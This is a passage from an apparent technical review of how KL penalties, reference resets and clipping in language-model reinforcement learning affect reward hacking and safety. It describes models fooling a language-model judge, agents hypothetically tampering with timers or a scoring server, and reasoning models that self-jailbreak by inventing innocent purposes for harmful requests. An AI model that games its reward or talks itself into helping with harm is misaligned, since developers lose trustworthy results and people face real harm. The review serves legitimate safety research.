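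Real rounds usually stop before the optimum. Stopping early adds less than r/β to the log-odds, so K overstates the accumulated evidence. It can also remove the protection for ties. In the earlier example with two correct responses, one gradient step moved their ratio from 6:1 to about 7:1. A fixed reference keeps pulling the ratio back towards 6:1, whereas resetting the reference after that step makes 7:1 the new baseline.

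### How closely real resets follow the algebra

Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence by training a 1-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts. The training reward came from a learned reward model, and a larger "gold" reward model stood in for true human preferences. One run reset its reference policy every 200 steps with β = 0.3, and another kept the original reference with β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, when the algebra predicts roughly equal results, the two runs had similar training reward, but the gold reward was much higher in the run with resets.

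Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than resetting the reference. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that continuing to train after the reward levels off moves the model into flatter regions, where small weight changes barely affect the reward and the reward model makes fewer mistakes. Each reset then starts the next round from such a region.

A reset can therefore do more than weaken the penalty, and the path training takes matters as well as where it ends. The advantage of resets varied by model and data set. On summarisation, they raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for this model, but made almost no difference for the largest Qwen model tested (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). On a second data set, of general instructions, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse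 for the other two. Win rates measure which response a judge prefers, so they give little information about rare unsafe behaviour.

### Speed limits and anchors

Clipping in PPO and GRPO limits changes only relative to π_old, the recent copy of the model that generated the current batch. The next batch comes from a newer copy, so clipping does not keep the model close to a fixed policy, although people sometimes assume it does. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, both distinguish π_old from the reference policy.

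The loss function in *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for training models to use software tools, does not compare the model with its starting point. The KL coefficient was 0, and the loss divides the current policy's probabilities by a copy of those same probabilities. The paper still describes clipping as a way to prevent "excessive deviation from the reference policy".

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run that used many versions of one model. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version, for 10,400 steps. It generated enough responses at a time for 16 steps, so π_old was never more than 16 steps old. It replaced the reference policy every 400 steps, which divides the run into 26 rounds. After the first round, the objective no longer used the starting model.

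Clipping restrains how fast a policy changes but doesn't limit how far it moves in total. Suppose the log-odds of an unsafe response rise by 0.001 per step, which is far too little for clipping to affect. Over 10,400 steps they rise by 10.4 nats, enough to raise the response's probability from 0.001 to 0.97.

Clipping can still allow large policy changes. In the first reinforcement learning stage for the final R1 model, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter to 10, so a token could become eleven times as likely as under π_old before clipping took effect. DeepSeek reports that lower values removed the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, while higher values risked instability.

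The limits in newer agent recipes also compare the model with a recent copy. They typically exclude a token from the update if the copy and the model in training give it probabilities that differ too much. According to Lambert, developers now worry about this gap because agents may act for more than 20 turns, parts of a response may come from an older copy, and the software that generates text gives slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In his team's runs with terminal agents, instabilities grew after 10 turns and were absent below 5.

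However, a policy trained without a KL penalty need not keep drifting from its starting model. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes on the open model OLMo-2-7B with β = 0. The reward climbed, while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. This fits the argument that on-policy training favours nearby solutions, but it is a single run, and the curves do not measure safety.

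### NVIDIA's prolonged training

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives the most detailed account of why developers reset the reference policy. NVIDIA researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They used roughly 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with rewards that a program could compute. They set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.0001.

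The researchers trained the model in eight consecutive runs and intervened between them as problems appeared. Near the end of the first run, validation scores became unstable. When the researchers continued that run, the score on competitive programming fell sharply. They instead replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's stored state (the running averages it uses to scale its steps), and scores improved again. During the third run, the model began repeating answers without stopping, so they added a penalty for responses that failed to end. Later they doubled the number of responses per prompt, reset the reference and optimizer twice more, and then doubled the context window.

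The researchers observed that the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on, which made policy updates smaller and smaller. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include this line of work, describes standard runs as stalling for this reason after a few hundred steps.

On the first view, a run that slows down because of the KL penalty may have reached the point where the penalty was supposed to stop it, since the reward and the penalty balance at the optimum of the penalised objective. NVIDIA's researchers treated the slowdown as an obstacle and changed the reference policy.

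It is still surprising that such a weak penalty could dominate, since at β = 0.0001 it takes 10,000 nats of divergence to cancel one unit of reward. The usual GRPO estimator of KL may partly explain this. The penalty's coefficient in the gradient at a sampled token is β(ρ − 1), where ρ is the reference's probability of that token divided by the trained policy's. If the reference gives the token 10,000 times the probability that the policy does, the coefficient is about 1, comparable to the effect of a good or bad score. A few such tokens could dominate an update even while the true KL remained modest. The researchers also saw sudden spikes in KL in some runs, which look more like instability than a smooth approach to an optimum.

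The average score rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the original model often put its answers to easy puzzles in the wrong kind of brackets and got no credit for them.

It is harder to judge how much of this came from moving the reference, because every hard reset also cleared the optimizer's state, and several coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of responses. No comparison run cleared the optimizer's state while keeping the original reference.

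The benchmarks included no safety test, so evidence about the model's safety has to come from people who tested it after its release. The resets probably removed little protection. In the two-response example, a single round at β = 0.0001 would already make the unsafe response practically certain at the optimum, even with a fixed reference.

### What developers do now

Early work on human feedback depended on the KL penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, found that coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best and that both 0 and 2 gave poor results. Recent coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 are much smaller, but they are hard to compare directly because the rewards are on different scales. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still describes a fixed reference policy as usual, most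 often the instruction-tuned model, but notes that an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint can be used instead.

Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* lists four projects from 2025 that argued for removing it: DAPO (an influential open training system), VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork. Ackermann and colleagues add the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo. GLM-5 and the later Kimi models also dropped the penalty. The earlier Kimi k1.5 did have a reference policy, but Zhang and Zhang note that its developers updated that policy repeatedly during training.

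Developers update the reference or drop the KL penalty mainly because reasoning models have to change a great deal. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration and stability. DAPO and the projects that agreed with it argue that models naturally diverge from their starting point as they learn long chains of reasoning. NVIDIA's researchers reply that this applies mostly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. They found that a small penalty helped keep training stable and responses varied in a model that could already reason.

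The type of reward also matters, because a learned reward model is trained on responses from the initial policy and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from it. The penalty keeps the policy where the model's scores are still reliable. A program that compares an answer with the correct one does not have this problem. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on school arithmetic with both kinds of reward, and the table gives their accuracy on test problems.

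| Model size and reward | No penalty | Fixed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, program | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, program | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, language-model judge | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, language-model judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and barely changed the larger model's. When a language model judged the answers, training the larger model without a penalty led it to fool the judge and almost stop giving correct answers. Dropping the penalty is therefore reasonable for accuracy when a program can check the answers, but the penalty may still have helped safety, which neither the program nor the test measures.

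Zhang and Zhang give the clearest evidence that a fixed reference can hold back learning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 8,000 updates with β = 0.01, using their own algorithm and refreshing the reference every 160 updates. This run averaged 46.58% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 32.96% with a fixed reference. If all 50 rounds had reached their optima, the result would have matched a single round at β = 0.0002. Standard GRPO with its initial reference fixed reached 42.64% in the same setting, so how much a fixed reference limits performance depends heavily on the algorithm.

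None of these reasons is that a moving reference is safe. Some developers reward safety directly instead. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used it with other preference rewards in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement learning stage. It kept this phase short because longer training on learned rewards can lead to reward hacking. Mathematically, rewards for safety accumulate across resets just as rewards for correct answers do, so a moving reference can strengthen safe behaviour if the reward favours it.

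The evidence above covers only developers who publish their training recipes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not published the KL coefficient or the reference schedule for their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell which of the three arrangements those models were trained with.

### An experiment that would separate the cases

To test this disagreement, developers would need to take one safety-trained model and give it equally long reinforcement learning with a fixed reference, with regular resets, and with no reference. Ackermann and colleagues tested all three on general instructions, but they trained for at most 1,000 steps and compared win rates. Zhang and Zhang trained long enough to include 50 refreshes, but they measured only mathematical performance.

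β would have to be large enough for the anchor to matter. At 0.0001 all three runs might behave alike, and a null result would be uninformative. A fourth run should keep the original reference but use β/K, where K is the number of rounds in the run with resets. If the algebra is a good guide, the two should end with similar rates of unsafe behaviour. If the path matters for safety as it did for summaries, they will differ. All the runs should clear the optimizer's state at the same steps, so that this cannot explain a difference.

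The training tasks should include some where an unsafe shortcut earns more reward than honest work and some where safe and unsafe methods earn the same. When the shortcut earns more, the algebra implies that unsafe behaviour will level off if the reference stays fixed and rise in stages if it is reset. When the rewards are equal, the original ratio of safe to unsafe methods should return under a fixed reference as training approaches the optimum, but it could drift if the reference is reset early or there is no reference.

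Throughout training, the researchers would have to measure KL from the original model and test safety on prompts both inside and outside the training tasks. The safety tests would need many samples. In the example at β = 1, the first round raises unsafe responses from 10 to about 27 in every 10,000, a change that a test with a few hundred prompts would probably miss. The models would also learn at different speeds in different runs, so the researchers should compare the runs at equal capability as well as at equal numbers of steps. Otherwise a run with a fixed reference could look safer merely because its model had learned less.

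## Whether the errors in the reward are small or extreme

Even with a fixed reference and a small KL, a policy can gain by exploiting mistakes in the reward, and how much it can gain depends on how large those mistakes get. If the worst mistakes are only a few times larger than the typical one, the policy has to move far from the reference to gain much from them. But if a handful of responses get enormous undeserved scores, giving one of them a tiny probability can be enough.

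### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy optimises an imperfect reward. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

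They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

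On these curves, best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the KL where its gold score peaked, and reinforcement learning loses them at about 7.4 times the KL of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell less steeply.

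Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At the same KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping the run early would have done. This is compatible with Ackermann and colleagues' finding that a penalty kept a model from fooling a language-model judge, because stopping early can prevent such failures even if the penalty doesn't improve the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be sensitive to their training settings, and that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

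Later work has extended the curves and explained part of their shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons between pairs of responses, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Any policy within K nats of the reference then gains at most

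$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If pM is 1,000, the second term is 7.6 nats. KL beyond that limit can't guarantee more true reward, because the data contain no more information about which responses are good. Even if pM is a million, the limit is only 14.5 nats, while a β of 0.001 can permit hundreds of nats of KL.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best attainable gold score depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the law remains untested in reinforcement learning.

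### Light and heavy tails

The bound of σ√(2K) depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. It also limits the damage from errors in the reward. If those errors are normally distributed under the reference with a standard deviation of 1, a policy within 2 nats of the reference can raise the average error by at most 2, and a policy within 8 nats can raise it by at most 4.

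Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this protection disappears when extreme errors are common enough. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

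Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, as do all bounded distributions. Power laws, which describe large financial gains and losses fairly well, have heavy tails.

Their two main results are about the reward's distribution under the reference policy:

- If the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL below ε.
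- If the reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does.

If utility is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their KL goes to zero. By the second result, their average utility can't exceed the reference's in the limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. These policies need almost no KL, less than the modest amount that Cohen and colleagues' simple policies needed.

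The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of responses with errors above some threshold t, without changing the relative probabilities among those responses or among the rest. For example, suppose errors above t have probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, for t of at least 1. Responses above the threshold then have an average error of 1.5t. The table shows policies that raise the total probability of these responses to 1/√t.

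| Threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Average reward from these errors | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

From the first row of the table to the last, the reward grows a thousandfold while the KL falls by a factor of more than 200. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same policies would have a KL of about 9.7, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nats, or roughly one nat per unit of reward.

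If the overscored responses are useless, none of these policies is better than the reference. The last one is hardly worse, since it behaves like the reference 9,999 times in 10,000. The outcome could still be catastrophic in the everyday sense if the model does something dangerous the other time, such as taking over the scoring server, rather than something that is only a nuisance, such as writing gibberish.

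The closed form for the KL-penalised optimum also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, which is infinite at every β for such a reward. A real model has a maximum response length, so it has finitely many possible responses and Z is finite, but a few extremely overscored responses can still account for most of Z.

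The theorem does not prove that training finds these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which might let utility grow too. They expect worse results when developers cap KL at a fixed value, because a policy can then raise its reward by making rare hacks more extreme. The problem also extends beyond KL. Under slightly stronger conditions, responses chosen at random from those above a reward threshold have no better than average utility as the threshold rises.

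### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises utility without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit. This seems to contradict the results of Gao and colleagues, whose gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those reward models depended on utility.

Their example shows how much independence matters. Let utility be normal with standard deviation 1. If the proxy adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 2 to every response, a response that scores 10 has an average utility of 2, and higher scores indicate higher utility. Suppose instead that the noise affects only responses with utility between −1 and 1, while the others get accurate scores. The noise is still light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But very high scores now come almost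 entirely from mediocre responses with lucky noise, so the average utility of the highest-scoring responses never gets far above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but responses near the top of the noisy range are the likeliest to score very high, which makes it 1.)

Light tails limit how much reward a policy can gain from errors at a given KL, but a developer can still set β too low. Pass-or-fail rewards have bounded errors, so their tails are light, yet in the two-response example an undeserved reward of 1 made the policy usually give the unsafe response at β = 0.1.

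### What the measurements cover

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The distribution of scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's distribution for random tokens. The larger model's distribution for random tokens was ambiguous.

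A sample of 16,000 contains little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy can make an event about that rare certain with a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, using an optimisation method designed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. If the scores were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the average by up to 5.2 standard deviations. These reward models look light-tailed, although the search didn't cover all sequences and a better search might find worse errors.

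That result may not hold for agents. Many agentic tasks have pass-or-fail rewards, which can't be heavy-tailed. The concern is greater for rewards with no natural ceiling. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded for profit. Similarly, an agent rewarded for making a program run faster could tamper with the timer and record a million-fold speed-up. Long episodes can also produce extreme rewards if the agent finds an action that earns reward every time it repeats it. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of tails for agentic rewards.

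Clipping the reward at a maximum makes any reward light-tailed, but it can introduce a new error. A trading agent with clipped profits receives the same reward for an enormous loss as for a large one. Clipping is safer in tasks where no output deserves an extreme score.

### Charging more for rare responses

KL averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so even an enormous ratio adds little to it, whereas the χ² divergence averages the ratio itself. In the table of heavy-tailed errors, χ² rises from about 10⁴ in the first row to 10¹⁶ in the last, so a χ² penalty would strongly discourage the policies that KL barely penalizes. This works if the errors have finite variance, as they do in the table. With even heavier tails, such a policy can make χ² vanish too.

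Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, and assume that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R. At the optimum, a response's ratio to the reference, ρ, satisfies

$$r=\beta\,(\rho+\log\rho)+\text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every response to a prompt. For large ratios, the optimum therefore grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. No response becomes more than about 1 + R/β times likelier, up to a constant factor, whereas under KL alone the limit is exp(R/β). The table applies both penalties to the earlier two-response example, in which the unsafe response starts at 0.001.

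| β | Unsafe probability, KL only | Unsafe probability, KL and χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.0088 |
| 0.01 | more than 0.999 | 0.096 |
| 0.001 | more than 0.999 | 0.99 |

The χ² term also makes a safer starting model much more protective. With KL alone, making the unsafe response a thousand times rarer in the starting model only halves the β at which the two responses become equally likely. With the χ² term, the same change lowers that β from 0.002 to 0.000002, because the protection grows in proportion to the rarity of the unsafe response instead of its logarithm.

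Huang and colleagues build the χ² penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They change one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio ρ with ρ + log ρ. They illustrate the benefit with an example in which the reference policy chooses among four actions. It takes a known, mediocre action worth 0.5 half the time, each of two rare actions 5% of the time, and a worthless fourth action the remaining 40%. One rare action is worth 1 and the other 0. If the preference data happen to include neither rare action, the learned reward may swap their values. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty then takes the worthless rare action 94% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference. With the χ² term, the optimal policy takes that action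 26% of the time and its average true reward is 0.36.

They prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover adequately, even if the data cover other policies poorly. The guarantee applies to training on a fixed set of preferences and does not address a long run in which the policy keeps generating new responses.

### Penalising where an agent ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast and left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

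Their theorem limits how far such a proxy can mislead. Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward in the states and actions that the base policy visits, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. Changing the policy can raise the average of the uncorrelated part by at most √(1 − c²) × √χ², where c is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. With c = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 standard deviations. Raising χ² to 4 reduces the guaranteed gain to 0.14, and if c is also lowered to 0.5, no true gain is guaranteed.

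The χ² here compares occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that two policies visit over time. The usual penalty compares the policies' choices in each state, and small differences in those choices can add up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment with a proxy reward that counted the cost of insulin, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

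Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and use its output to estimate the ratio. They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength (higher is better).

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
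|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Base policy, untrained | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

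Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose simulation, almost all the further improvement came from penalising the states visited, and the choice between KL and χ² made little difference. For the chatbot, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which developers normally don't have.

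For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, but they did not train any such models. Kwa and colleagues write that a KL penalty on occupancy has the same weakness to heavy tails as a KL penalty on actions.

### Restricting the direction of updates

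In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict how the weights change instead of what the policy outputs. They first train briefly on clean, supervised examples and, for each weight matrix, compute the few directions that account for most of the resulting change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the component of each gradient along those directions. The idea is that learning a task and learning to exploit a loophole move the weights differently. In their runs, the main direction of change stayed fairly stable when the model learned honestly and rotated much more when it learned to hack.

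They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a planted loophole, using a KL penalty with β = 0.001 in every run. The table gives the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
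| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The ordinary run was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps, despite the KL penalty. The scores appear to be success rates, which are bounded, so this failure did not require extreme rewards.

Projection delayed the hacking but may not prevent it permanently. With 5 or 10 directions, the runs showed no hacking until about step 200. If the stated batch size counts responses, two epochs come to about 190 steps, so the table would end just before that point. With one direction, the proxy reward had not saturated after 400 steps, though such a tight restriction may limit what the model can learn. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one small model and one loophole.

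### A conservative start that may backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative earlier training made later reward hacking worse. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, using β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where a higher β is more conservative. They then trained each copy by reinforcement learning against the average of three small reward models, while measuring its accuracy on school arithmetic. Hacking damage, measured as the accumulated amount by which proxy gains exceeded true gains, was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively.

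The result is based on only three settings of β, and three values would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The online KL penalty also grew with β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a conservative start from that of a stronger penalty later. The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes responses less varied, but the three copies had almost identical entropy before reinforcement learning, and the proof in the appendix implies that entropy rises with β.

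The damage measure is also fragile. It divides each reward by its starting value, which can produce huge numbers when that value is near zero. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means that the true reward gained more than the proxy. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more values of β and more models. For now, the study is only weak evidence that conservative training is harmful, though it does give a reason to test whether such training helps.

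### Measuring the tails of agentic rewards

Developers could measure how the errors in a particular reward grow as they become rarer. They would run the reference model on many agentic tasks, score each episode with both the training reward and a careful independent check, and rank the episodes by how much the training reward overscored them. The tail is light if each thousandfold drop in probability adds a roughly constant amount to the error. It is heavy if each such drop makes the error several times larger, as in the power-law example, where the error grows tenfold.

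Sampling a million episodes would reveal errors that occur with a probability as low as about one in a million, or 13.8 nats. To find rarer errors, researchers could train a policy to seek episodes that the reward scores too highly and record how much KL the policy needs for each additional unit of error.

Researchers could then train agents on the original reward and on a clipped version, using a KL penalty in some runs and, in others, a χ² penalty on the states visited, and compare true performance at equal total KL. If extreme scores cause the damage, clipping should remove most of it, and the χ² penalty should outperform KL by a wide margin on the original reward. If the agents still hack the clipped reward, as Deng and colleagues' model hacked a reward that was apparently bounded, the main problem would be how often an unsafe shortcut earns more than honest work, rather than the size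 of the errors.

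## Whether the reward is neutral towards safety or opposed to it

Tasks differ in how often an unsafe shortcut earns more reward than honest work. A program that checks answers to algebra problems gives no points for helping someone commit a crime, so developers usually treat its reward as neutral towards safety. But when a model can fool a coding test, it can earn more reward by breaking the rules than by following them. If closeness to the starting model keeps a model safe, safe behaviour should survive both kinds of reward. Under the middle view, and according to the penalty's critics, it should fade when a violation is rewarded.

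A reward is neutral towards a habit if, on the training prompts, responses that show the habit score the same on average as responses that don't. A mathematics run doesn't train on harmful requests, so it can change the model's answers to them only through the shared weights. Even a mathematics reward is slightly opposed to refusing, since declining to solve a problem scores zero. But a model that refuses one mathematics problem in 10,000 rarely produces a refusal for reinforcement learning to discourage.

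### Models that recognise harm and help anyway

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) report a very large loss of safety after apparently neutral training. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to nine open-weight reasoning models trained on subjects such as mathematics, science and code. GPT-5 rated each final answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help), and they counted any answer rated 2 or more as harmful. The baseline models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, compared with between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models.

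The threshold is low, because an answer gets a 2 for a single non-trivial detail or for vague general guidance. Yong and Bach also fixed the written reasoning at 500 tokens, which is short for such models. Both choices make their percentages hard to compare with those from other benchmarks, but neither could easily produce a gap of more than 55 percentage points.

The reasoning models could still identify the requests as harmful. Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the requests as safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. Their written reasoning often noted that a request was illegal and then suggested an innocent purpose for it. In one example, the reasoning suggested that someone asking how to steal credit card details might be a security professional testing defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful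 answers, and in more than 85% of those cases the reasoning had correctly identified the harm.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) also found that reasoning models can recognise harm and then fail in later steps of their reasoning. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found misalignment when training or prompting introduced certain patterns of reasoning.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses mattered by having the model rewrite self-jailbreaking sentences without them. They measured the effect along two directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), one that tracks compliance and one that tracks how harmful a request seems. In 102 examples, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. With the rewritten sentences, neither score changed by more than 0.2. However,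 the 7-billion-parameter model they studied most closely already had a raised compliance score before it wrote any reasoning, so the excuses are only part of the explanation.

The models could still label harmful requests correctly but no longer tended to act on those labels, so a developer who tested only the labeling would have thought their safety training was intact.

### The starting models behind the comparison

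Yong and Bach list only two of the nine models as trained by reinforcement learning alone. Five were trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models, which developers call distillation when the aim is to pass on a stronger model's abilities. One was trained both ways, and the last model's training is unknown. Yong and Bach show each model's rate in a bar chart but print no separate figures for the two reinforcement learning models, so the most precise figure in their text is the range of 60% to 95%.

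The first of these two is Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which NVIDIA trained for a prolonged period with a weak KL penalty and repeated reference resets. Yong and Bach explain in a footnote that NVIDIA started reinforcement learning from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but that they compared Nemotron with Qwen2.5-Instruct, an earlier model without reasoning training. Both of the other R1-distilled models they tested were in the 60–95% range without any reinforcement learning. Nemotron may therefore have stopped refusing harmful requests before NVIDIA's run began, so the comparison can't show how that run affected its safety.

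The other is UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training it with GRPO for 140 steps on mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. The training started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model that had not been tuned for chat. Yong and Bach give UniReason's base model only as "Qwen3" and describe the baselines as safety-aligned. A harmful-answer rate below 5% would be typical of the chat model but surprising for the pretrained one. If Yong and Bach used the chat model as the baseline, UniReason did not lose that model's safety training, because UniReason never had that training.

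| Model | Training | Base model listed by Yong and Bach | Model it started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (three sizes) | Supervised | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Supervised | Qwen | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Nemotron-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | R1-distilled Qwen |
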